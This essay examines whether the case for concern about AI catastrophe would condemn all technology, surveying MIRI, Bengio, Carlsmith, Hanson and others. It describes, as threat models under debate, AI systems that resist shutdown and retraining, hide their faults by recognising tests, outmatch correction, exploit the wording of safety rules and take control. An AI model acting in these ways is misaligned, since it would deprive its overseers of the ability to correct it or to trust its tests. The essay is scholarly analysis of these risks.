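# Does the case for concern about AI catastrophe argue against all technology? The objection, the replies and the precautionary principle

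## What the case for concern about AI catastrophe claims

The case for concern about AI catastrophe is an argument that artificial intelligence, if companies make it capable enough, could kill humanity or permanently end human control of the future. Those who accept it conclude that governments should slow the development of AI, attach conditions to it or stop it. Critics reply that people could have made the same argument against fire, the printing press and every later invention, and that a world that had accepted it would have none of these things. This reply, known as the generality objection, holds that the case for concern would count against all technological progress if people accepted it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on exactly what the case for concern claims and which policy people use it to support.

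### The argument in five steps

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the most sweeping version of the case. MIRI is an American non-profit that has worked on the subject for two decades. Yoshua Bengio presents a more moderate version in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He is among the most cited AI researchers and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The two versions differ on how likely the catastrophe is and what to do about it, but they share most of the steps in the argument.

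The argument starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building systems that can do anything a human mind can do. Proponents expect success to lead quickly to superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. MIRI gives physical reasons to doubt that progress would stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power to a machine far more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull. Bengio gives a reason that doesn't depend on new hardware. Once a company has trained one system as good as the best AI researchers, it can run hundreds of thousands of copies at the same time, all working on the next system.

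The second step is that a superintelligence may have goals its makers did not intend. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps steering events towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which switches to another plan for winning whenever one is blocked. Long and complicated tasks require the same persistence, and companies are trying to build it because it is worth money. But they cannot write a chosen goal into the system. They adjust a neural network until its outputs score well in training, and many different goals are compatible with good scores. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but left humans with a taste for sugar. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Bengio has a similar worry about instructions. When an AI's main goal conflicts with its safety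 rules, a capable system will tend to find an interpretation that fits the wording of the rules but not their purpose, as corporate lawyers do with statutes.

Engineers normally correct a faulty product, so the third step of the argument explains why they might fail to correct an AI system. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps its present goal and controls more resources. A system that selects actions by their effect on its goal will therefore tend to select actions that prevent shutdown and retraining. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. MIRI argues that testing offers limited protection because nobody can safely create the one situation that matters, in which the system really could take control.

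Philosophers dispute this third step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the classic argument must show not only that power is useful, but also that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue their goals far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The paper finds significant obstacles to both an informal argument for that claim and a leading mathematical one. One problem is that the mathematical work defines "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could have or seek that ability without taking anything away from humans.

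The fourth step is that the catastrophe would be permanent. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Bengio observes that two parties keep a bargain only while neither is confident of defeating the other, and people facing a much more capable adversary would have little to bargain with. Engineers usually improve a design by finding out why the last one failed. MIRI argues that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave nobody to investigate it.

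The fifth step concludes from these four that society should slow, stop or place conditions on the development of such systems. Deliberate misuse, such as using AI to design a pathogen, is a different route to disaster, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats it separately from loss of control. An argument from misuse does not need the second and third steps. It is also much more like familiar worries about older technologies, which makes it more vulnerable to the generality objection.

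### The policies that people draw from it

"Slow, condition or stop" covers very different measures, and the generality objection does not weigh equally on all of them.

The mildest policy is research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes work on measuring the abilities a system would need before it could escape human control, such as copying itself without help or resisting shutdown. The objection has almost no force against this policy, because if people in fifteenth-century Mainz had applied it to the printing press, they would have studied the press while continuing to print.

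Testing before release requires more of developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary. Governments already require tests of medicines and aircraft, so a critic does little to weaken the case for testing by showing that the same reasoning applies to other dangerous products. The harder problem is practical, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

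Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing certain systems. Bengio favours laws that set broad principles and leave the regulator room to adapt, and cites the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States. The objection starts to apply here, because an inventor who must ask for permission may be refused, and a general duty to ask would have held back many inventions whose benefits nobody could have demonstrated beforehand.

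A pause halts work on more capable systems for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. MIRI wants governments to prepare for one by building what it calls an off switch. They would track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and decide in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban will still support this, because the same measures would help in smaller accidents.

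The strictest proposal is prohibition. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for a globally coordinated ban on developing superintelligence, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt would have to bind all the relevant companies and governments. MIRI's ban could end, but not until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity, which could take generations. The objection is strongest against this proposal, because a similar rule for all technology would have barred early humans from using fire, as they had no scientists to establish that it was safe.

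Some informed people reject the strong measures without dismissing the dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be like electricity or the internet.

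### What AI can do now, and how far informed people differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence published before December 2025. By then, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. At the end of 2026, the strongest systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They still fail at some tasks that people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of its time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones. By August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* referred to a body of experiments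 on shutdown resistance and self-replication.

There is still no agreement about the danger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The median changed little with the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports a median of 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other. The choice of respondents matters much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard, and their median answer before it began was between 40% and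 60%.

Newer forecasts put the risk higher if AI progresses faster. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts about a somewhat different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI develops slowly, and at 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates of the chance of "doom", ranging from under 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), although they do not all mean the same thing by the word. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

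Some of this spread arises because moderate disagreements about each step of the argument can compound into a large disagreement about its conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period to 2070: powerful AI agents become feasible; there are strong incentives to build them; aligned ones (those whose goals match their makers' intentions) are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some misaligned ones seek power; the problem grows until humanity has lost all control; and that loss is an existential catastrophe. All six must hold, so their probabilities multiply. A reader who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 53% chance of catastrophe, while one who gives each premise 50% gets less than 2%.

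### Risk, uncertainty and the burden of proof

Economists since Frank Knight (1921) have distinguished *risk*, where people know the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they do not. A casino knows that a given number on a European roulette wheel comes up once in 37 spins on average. Nobody has a similar record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds of catastrophe. Bengio concedes that the only figures available are subjective estimates, which he would trust roughly as far as economists' long-range forecasts. He considers the estimates useful evidence but not enough to settle policy alone.

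The difference matters because the usual way of deciding whether to take a risk requires probabilities. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an invention will save 1,000 lives if it goes well and kill 10,000 people if it goes badly. With a 5% chance of going badly, the expected result is 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 10,000, a gain of 450 lives. With a 20% chance, it is 800 − 2,000, a loss of 1,200. The expected gain becomes a loss when the chance of going badly exceeds about 9%. If people know only that the chance lies somewhere between 1% and 20%, they can't use this calculation to decide whether to go ahead.

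The larger the possible loss, the lower the tipping point. If the bad outcome would kill a million people, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to cancel the gain, and if the loss is infinite, any chance at all is enough. The infinite case has the same structure as Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight possibility of eternal reward or punishment should settle how a person lives. An argument of this kind would condemn every technology. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), grants that even the first vaccination carried some minuscule chance of producing a pathogen that killed everyone. Bengio answers that the researchers' median of 5% is far from minuscule, and that losses do not have to be infinite to be unacceptable. This answer holds only to the extent that the 5% is more than a guess.

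The *burden of proof* is the rule about who must produce evidence, and who loses if there is not enough of it. It decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Bengio places it on those who are not worried, and wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to fear. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) place it on those who are worried. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, they complain of "vague theoretical arguments" where they had expected evidence. Either choice carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench useless rules and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

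### The three forms of the objection

The generality objection has three forms, which need different evidence and can succeed or fail separately. The logical form is the charge that the case for concern proves too much, meaning that its premises also lead to a conclusion known to be false. Every new technology has unknown effects and some conceivable path to disaster, so if that were enough to condemn AI, it would also condemn the plough. The inductive form is that people have raised alarms about new technologies many times and were mostly wrong, so this alarm is probably wrong too. The causal form is a slippery slope argument, which claims that accepting one step makes further, unwanted steps likely or unavoidable. Someone who makes this argument can grant that AI is a special case and still fear that the laws, agencies and public moods that restrain AI will go on to restrain every other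 technology.

Someone who distrusts modern technology in general could ignore the objection, but many people who fear AI cannot, because they want faster progress nearly everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Are you anti-technology?*, on their book's website, say they support nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test treatments. They also defend London's coal-burning industrialisation, despite the lung cancer it caused. In their view, AI differs in scope because it puts the whole species at risk. Alexander calls science and technology "great bets" and wishes the world had built more nuclear plants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, writes in *the dial of progress* (2023) that if a single dial controlled all progress, he would turn it up about as far as it goes. If the logical form of the objection is sound,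 these writers must give up either their fear or their enthusiasm. The causal form would be worse for them, because it could be true even if they are right about AI, and their own campaign would then be harming the things they most want to see built.

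## The argument that the same reasoning would condemn every technology

The logical form of the generality objection has four steps:

1. Nobody should build a technology that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody can show to be safe.
2. Every technology could cause a catastrophe by some chain of events, and nobody can show beforehand that it won't.
3. So nobody should ever have built any technology.
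4. That is absurd, so the rule in step 1 is false.

The argument is valid, since anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 has to accept step 3. Step 2 is hard to deny if "could" only means "is not impossible". Ploughs, for example, helped feed cities, which raised armies that eventually acquired nuclear weapons. Nobody in fifteenth-century Mainz could have proved that the printing press would never contribute to a disaster of that size. Step 4 is just as hard to deny, because most people now alive could not feed themselves without technology. The premise to give up is therefore the rule in step 1.

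A single worthwhile invention that could have caused a catastrophe, and that nobody could have shown to be safe, is enough to refute a rule with no exceptions, so the objection does not depend on every technology being dangerous. But this shows only that the rule has exceptions, not that AI is one of them. A critic who wants companies to press ahead with AI needs a further argument that it is.

The objection succeeds against people who say that any risk of extinction is unacceptable, however small, or that AI must stop because nobody can rule out disaster. Few of the people who fear AI hold so strict a rule, though it is more common in casual argument. MIRI comes close, since its proposed ban would last until scientists agreed that it was safe to proceed. However, MIRI applies this standard to a technology that it expects to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares demand nothing like it of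 nuclear reactors or medical trials.

### Barnett's parody

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, the computations that produce new models. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, parodied this kind of reasoning on April Fools' Day. In *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, Barnett (2023) complained that Yudkowsky's proposal did not go nearly far enough.

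Barnett's parody keeps the structure of Yudkowsky's article but changes what would be restricted. Instead of Yudkowsky's ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, which would come down as training methods improved, Barnett proposes a ceiling on calories, which would come down in case natural selection keeps making people cleverer. He replaces government tracking of specialised chips with a plan to track gazelles and deal with any tribe that catches too many. The parody also calls for eliminating roads, books, tables, hand axes and the knowledge of how to make fire. Barnett considers an exception for germ theory but offers to drop it if it complicates matters.

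His reason is that any exception makes it more likely that people will rebuild civilisation within a few thousand years and start training AI again. This differs slightly from the four-step argument. Barnett's ban covers any distant ancestor of something that might cause a catastrophe, even a hand axe. His parody therefore works against an even stricter rule, that people should accept any sacrifice to reduce the chance of catastrophe by any amount. That rule has no stopping point, as readers showed in the comments. One proposed outlawing thought about technology, another proposed a lifeless planet, since life might evolve intelligence again, and a third suggested destroying the universe. A reader called Portia took the parody more seriously, and objected to reasoning in which "the horror of the horrifying scenario always wins", however low or uncertain its probability.

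People who want to prevent existential catastrophe can't consistently adopt a rule that condemns every technology. If humanity destroyed all its technology for good, it would lose most of what it could ever achieve, which is an existential catastrophe by definition. For the same reason, they can't consistently demand a permanent ban on AI if most of what humanity could achieve depends on it. Alexander accepts part of this in Astral Codex Ten, where he calls it "pretty depressing" to imagine a world that never tries to build AI and dies of something else a century or two later.

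### Possibility and probability

Defenders of the case for concern reply that it rests on more than the mere possibility of catastrophe. They describe a mechanism by which AI would come to resist correction, and they assign a substantial probability to the resulting catastrophe.

This reply shows that the word "could" is ambiguous. Suppose the rule in step 1 applies only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is zero, step 2 is true of every technology, but hardly anyone holds the rule. If the threshold is 1%, many more people would accept the rule, but step 2 is false, because nobody had grounds for thinking that the printing press had a 1% chance of killing everyone. The objection works against people who fear AI only if there is a threshold that they accept and that the risk from every technology exceeds.

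The risk that researchers attribute to AI is far higher than the risks that everyone accepts. Astral Codex Ten gives one in a hundred billion as an illustrative figure for the risk in the first vaccination. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk from AI is 5%, which is five billion times higher. A threshold anywhere between those two figures would allow vaccination and still count against AI.

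Critics have a better argument about the 5%. People could have supplied a mechanism and a frightening number for many earlier technologies. Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They could point to weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste, and Aaronson has never read of one who felt any doubt. They made nuclear power slower and more expensive to build, which increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels, and Aaronson blames them for helping to create today's climate crisis. Some of their fears were correct, since Chernobyl did melt down, but they misjudged the size of the danger compared with the danger of going without nuclear power. A real mechanism is therefore not enough to justify stopping a technology, and how often such warnings have proved right is a question of base rates.

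### Features said to set AI apart

Another reply is that AI differs from earlier technologies such as the printing press. Alexander argues that other technologies fail in limited and predictable ways. A faulty aeroplane, for example, crashes and people find out. A faulty AI might appear to work well while it prepared to do as much damage as possible, and there might be millions of copies before anyone noticed. Alexander grants that the opponents of every technology may also have a story about why theirs is a special case, and he puts more weight on the argument against ever staking everything on one bet.

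Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences between superintelligence and nuclear weapons in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on their book's website. A nuclear weapon is not smarter than its owners, does not make plans, and cannot copy or improve itself. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful it will be before they build it, and most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors. A laboratory that has made one bomb can't field 100,000 more a week later. They add that humanity gets only one attempt with superintelligence.

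Some of these ten differences concern people more than technology. Investors are paying for very rapid growth in AI, researchers disagree about whether it could kill anyone, and world leaders do not fear it as they fear nuclear war. All of that could change within a year without any change in the AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that AI could be easier to manage than a reactor in one respect. Designers who fully understood what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the laws of physics that govern a reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody is close to this level of understanding.

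Five features that AI may have matter most in these accounts. They need narrow definitions, because in a loose sense a forest fire also acts on its own. A technology *hides its faults* if it behaves well in a test because it recognises the test. It *acts on its own* if it chooses its own steps towards a goal, and it *outmatches* people if it can anticipate and defeat their attempts to correct it. It *spreads worldwide* if one fault can harm people on every continent, and it *allows no second try* if its first serious failure could leave nobody able to recover. The table applies these definitions to seven cases.

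| Technology | Hides its faults | Acts on its own | Outmatches people | Spreads worldwide | Allows no second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | No | No, though it spreads without direction | No | No, each fire is local | No |
| Printing | No | No, people choose the texts | No, though censors failed to contain it | Yes, but slowly | No |
| Vaccination | No, though small trials miss rare side effects | No, though live vaccines copy themselves | No | Yes, if many countries use the same vaccine | No, doctors can withdraw a vaccine |
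| Nuclear power | No | No, though a chain reaction sustains itself | No, though an accident can outpace its operators | Partly, fallout crosses borders | No |
| CFCs | No, though nobody noticed the damage for decades | No | No | Yes, through the atmosphere | No, governments phased them out |
| Engineered pathogens | No, though they can spread before symptoms appear | No, though they reproduce and evolve | No, though they can evolve resistance to drugs | Yes | Possibly |
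| AI | Partly: models can recognise some tests, but lasting deception is disputed | Yes, when it works as an agent | Disputed, and not yet true in general | Yes, as copied software | Disputed |

Worldwide spread is the feature AI most clearly shares with other technologies. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular refrigerants until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects the whole planet from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer has begun to recover. Alexander includes CFCs among the inventions that went badly but that society mostly recovered from. A failure can therefore reach everyone and still be slow enough to repair, so worldwide spread can't justify a ban without one of the other features.

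Printing resembles AI in a way that the strict definitions exclude. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* quotes LeCun, speaking in a public debate, on the Catholic Church's fear that the press would make it lose control of dogma. LeCun meant this as an example of a mistaken alarm. The Church did lose much of that control, and later generations reject its view that this was a disaster. But the control passed to other people, who wrote and read the books, and not to the press itself.

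Of the other six, engineered pathogens are the most like AI, because a sufficiently lethal one might leave too few survivors to recover. If the list of features counted against something that people clearly ought to build, the objection would succeed. But here it counts against making highly lethal, contagious germs, which most people already want to prevent. Alexander's example is a virus laboratory run by Osama bin Laden, which nobody would excuse on the ground that past fears of progress did more harm than progress itself. The match with pathogens also suggests that the list is not just a description of AI presented as a general principle. It allows for further dangerous inventions, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of technologies to balls drawn from an urn.

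Of these seven cases, only AI has the other three features. Hiding faults matters most for the comparison because it changes what a test can establish. Suppose an unsafe reactor would fail any given test one time in ten. It would pass 50 independent tests in a row only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so passing them all is strong evidence that a reactor is safe. An unsafe AI that recognised every test and hid its faults would pass all 50, so its results would not be evidence of safety.

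AI can act on its own, but this alone is not alarming, since a self-driving car does the same. The concern also depends on whether AI will hide its faults for long, outmatch everyone who tries to correct it and leave no chance to recover, and informed people disagree about this. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which many organisations supply many competing AIs and change is rapid but mostly gradual. These organisations and their customers would suffer most of the harm from a failure, so they would have good reason to look for one. Hanson expects them to test AIs in unusual situations, especially for deception, much as employers and owners do with people. The reactor example shows why this could help. If the unsafe AI recognised only half of its tests and failed one in ten of the others, it would pass all 50 about 8% of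 the time, so a clean record would again be evidence of safety.

Hanson also doubts that being outmatched is new. Advertisers and video-game designers have long been better at persuading people than any individual is at resisting, and people cope by listening to rival persuaders and trusting other organisations to advise them. This works only as long as the rivals do not combine. In the comments under an essay by Carlsmith, a reader defending Hanson argued that they would not. The reader said that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but have no common cause and never do, and that AIs might be equally divided. Another reader replied that division among AIs helps only if many of them are reliably on humanity's side.

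The reply therefore answers the logical objection by making the case for concern depend on predictions. An argument about a technology that deceives its testers and defeats attempts to correct it does not condemn printing, but it applies to AI only if AI will do those things. *But AI is Different*, an anonymous essay, objects that defenders can protect these predictions from any counterargument. If critics cite a precedent, defenders answer that superintelligence lies outside every reference class, and if critics point to a bottleneck such as the supply of computing power, defenders answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. The essay adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

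The complaint is fair when people use "superintelligence" to mean something that can overcome any obstacle. But an AI agent called Luci pointed out in a reply to the essay that the complaint applies equally to the critics, because if nobody can predict an unprecedented system, nobody can be confident that it will resemble earlier technologies. Another reader thought history was a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI can automate all mental work, since electricity and television never had an obvious way of doing that. Some of the disputed features can also be observed. Testers can measure how often a model recognises a test, and a defender who says in advance which results would be reassuring has made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

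### Hanson's comparison with human descendants

The table compares AI with tools and germs, but Hanson compares it with people, who also hide their faults, act on their own and often outmatch the older generation that tries to correct them. His version of the objection is more serious than Barnett's because it applies the mechanism in the case for concern to future generations of humans.

Hanson's 2023 version starts from the observation that human cultures are very flexible. Values have changed along with technology and the economy, and faster as growth has sped up. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases three debates in which Hanson made this case. Forager values gave way to farmer values, and rich societies have since partly returned to forager ones. Twenty thousand years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years. A few centuries ago it doubled every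 thousand years, and now it doubles about every 15. Hanson expects the pace to increase at least fiftyfold within the next century. Ten years would then bring as much cultural change as five hundred years at today's pace.

People alive today might therefore share the world with human descendants who have very different values and much more power. This is very close to what people fear from AI, yet hardly anyone wants to stop economic growth to prevent it. Hanson infers that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future in general. In his view, earlier generations would have blocked most of the changes that produced the modern world if they had seen them coming. He also predicts that a world that stops AI will then stop other changes, which is the causal form of the objection.

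When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Hanson returned to the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), saying that their arguments "prove way too much". He summarizes them as claiming that nobody can predict what AIs will want once they are powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill everyone. He then applies the same reasoning to human descendants. If selection or training changes most future people and leaves a small group as it was, nobody can predict what the changed majority will want, and the majority will be much more powerful. By the same reasoning, the majority would kill the minority, so people today must prevent that majority from existing.

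One weakness in this parallel is the step from strange desires to killing. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains that this step holds for an agent that tries to get as much as possible of what it wants. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they will fight over energy if both projects are short of it. People with unusual tastes rarely behave like that. If AIs don't either, Hanson is right to treat the two cases alike, and neither is very frightening. But if AIs do behave that way, the cases differ on the most important point, which is whether strange desires lead to killing.

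Hanson has another explanation for why people rarely kill for gain. In Quillette, he points out that working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their property. He thinks the law, fear of disapproval and fear of becoming victims of the next such revolution prevent this more than kindness does, and he expects similar incentives to restrain AIs. Carlsmith replies that laws protect people because someone can enforce them, and that they might not keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. He also thinks that companies training AIs for humanlike jobs isn't enough reason to conclude that the AIs will have humanlike values.

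Other replies concern how far human values can drift. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, suggested in her debate with Hanson that surface values change a lot, while core values, such as enjoying one's life, change much less. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than modern people do. A commenter on Grace's post about the debate, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, attributed this core to biology, arguing that raising children works because the structure of the human brain limits what they can become, and that an AI raised the same way would have no such limits. Hanson sees much less of a difference between humans and AI, because culture has made humans pliable too.

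Mowshowitz, in Lantz's paraphrase, would be mostly content with a galaxy that held the values of China in 2000 BC. He also thought an ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would recover from the shock and find much to like. Hanson listed what such visitors would hate, including the neglect of their gods and ancestors, disrespect for elders, and promiscuity. Both may be right, because a visitor could hate all of that and still prefer the modern world to an empty one.

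Aaronson attributed the difference to speed. People can accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if it eventually leads somewhere very strange, but a sudden takeover leaves them little chance to influence what replaces them. Hanson replied that this is an argument for slowing all change. He has since added that he doesn't see why calendar years should matter, rather than the number of events the creatures involved live through. But the calendar matters a great deal to living humans, because they experience events at a human pace. A transition that felt long to fast-thinking AIs could be over before any parliament had time to respond.

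Hanson's remaining challenge is that if artificial descendants would be no more dangerous than biological ones, preferring the biological ones needs a justification. He suspects that the preference is a prejudice, which he calls "othering", the habit of treating outsiders with suspicion because they are different. In his debate with Mowshowitz, he compared it with favouring humans who stay on Earth over humans who settle in space. People on Earth could prevail today by preventing anyone from leaving, but they would limit their own family line. Someone who favours their relatives or home region at least helps their own genes or ideas survive. AIs could not inherit human genes, but Hanson thinks they could inherit human ideas, such as a preference for democracy over autocracy. Mowshowitz answered that nobody knows how to ensure that they do. He was content to demand much more conformity from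 AIs than from grandchildren, and said he would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to.

Carlsmith denies that all fear of outsiders is prejudice. If a man likes murder, it is reasonable to fear him, even if he is also different from us. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs would be no more murderous than future humans, and Carlsmith thinks he has not argued for this enough.

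Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about drifting values more seriously, but he doubts that it supports leaving the future alone. If human descendants would create a world that is worthless by present standards, that seems to be a reason for more control over the future. Hanson often asks whether modern people are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix their descendants' values. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature, even one that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, would be glad that nobody had given it different values. He thinks it would be better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood the result. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would come to see that he had been wrong. But Hanson can't rely on that answer, because he denies that reason has much to do with how values change. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling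 what future people value, and thinks that people who work on AI should be too.

One reader of Grace's post nearly accepted the conclusion that Hanson considers absurd. The reader argued that drifting values would be a problem even if AI were perfectly safe, and that AI only makes the problem arrive sooner. In this reader's view, it would have been prudent to agree treaties on AI before the steam engine and refine them over the centuries. Comparing AI with human descendants does not count against this position, because someone who holds it is worried about both.

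Hanson has moved some way towards the same worry. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that human cultures now drift faster than they used to, with less variety and less selection to weed out harmful changes. He suspects that this is making them worse at sustaining themselves, and cites falling fertility as one sign. A shrinking population would eventually halt innovation, and he estimates that the progress left before then amounts to a little over half a century's worth at earlier rates. He proposes AI as a remedy. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that market competition will shape AI cultures more strictly than people allow it to shape their own, provided that no law ties AIs to human culture. A commenter asked why anyone would want AI cultures that are better at surviving, when the obvious way for them to adapt would be to do without humans.

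## Whether technology in general is growing more dangerous

Critics who raise the generality objection consider it plainly absurd to fear technology in general. Some technologists and philosophers partly share this fear. They think continued invention risks catastrophe with or without AI, although hardly any of them want invention to stop. If they are right, showing that the case for concern about AI also applies to other technologies does not refute it, because some of those technologies may deserve concern too.

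### Joy's call to give up some research

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. He gave two reasons for his worry about the new fields. First, building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and protected information, but designing germs or microscopic machines might take little more than knowledge. Small groups could then do what only states had done before. Second, the products might copy themselves, so one machine could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

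Joy did not expect defences to keep up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed protecting the natural world with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, and Joy replied that such a system might attack living things. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies, a step he called relinquishment, and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder with the new technologies, because companies do most of the work on them. Inspectors would have to see trade secrets, and ordinary people would lose some privacy.

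The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but thought Joy wanted to give up too much. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that no government can cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because engineers in almost every industry are making things smaller. A ban on the whole field would drive it underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which people once feared would destroy computer networks. Defenders kept up with them, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. However, nobody can restore a population from a backup, as an engineer can with an infected computer.

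Others rejected relinquishment altogether. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called it a utopian fantasy that would become a "frightening dystopia" if anyone enforced it. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who argued that people can't tell whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. But people don't need to add up all the effects of an invention to see that some, such as weaponised smallpox, are worth avoiding.

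Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Both groups overlooked the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Warnings can also prompt people to prevent the predicted harm, as Brown and Duguid think Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation did. This is a reason to expect society to cope, but only if enough people take the warnings seriously. Neither side's technical forecasts have aged well. Joy thought a breakthrough to machines that assemble products molecule by molecule was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language skills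 of a five-year-old.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) made this kind of worry more precise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

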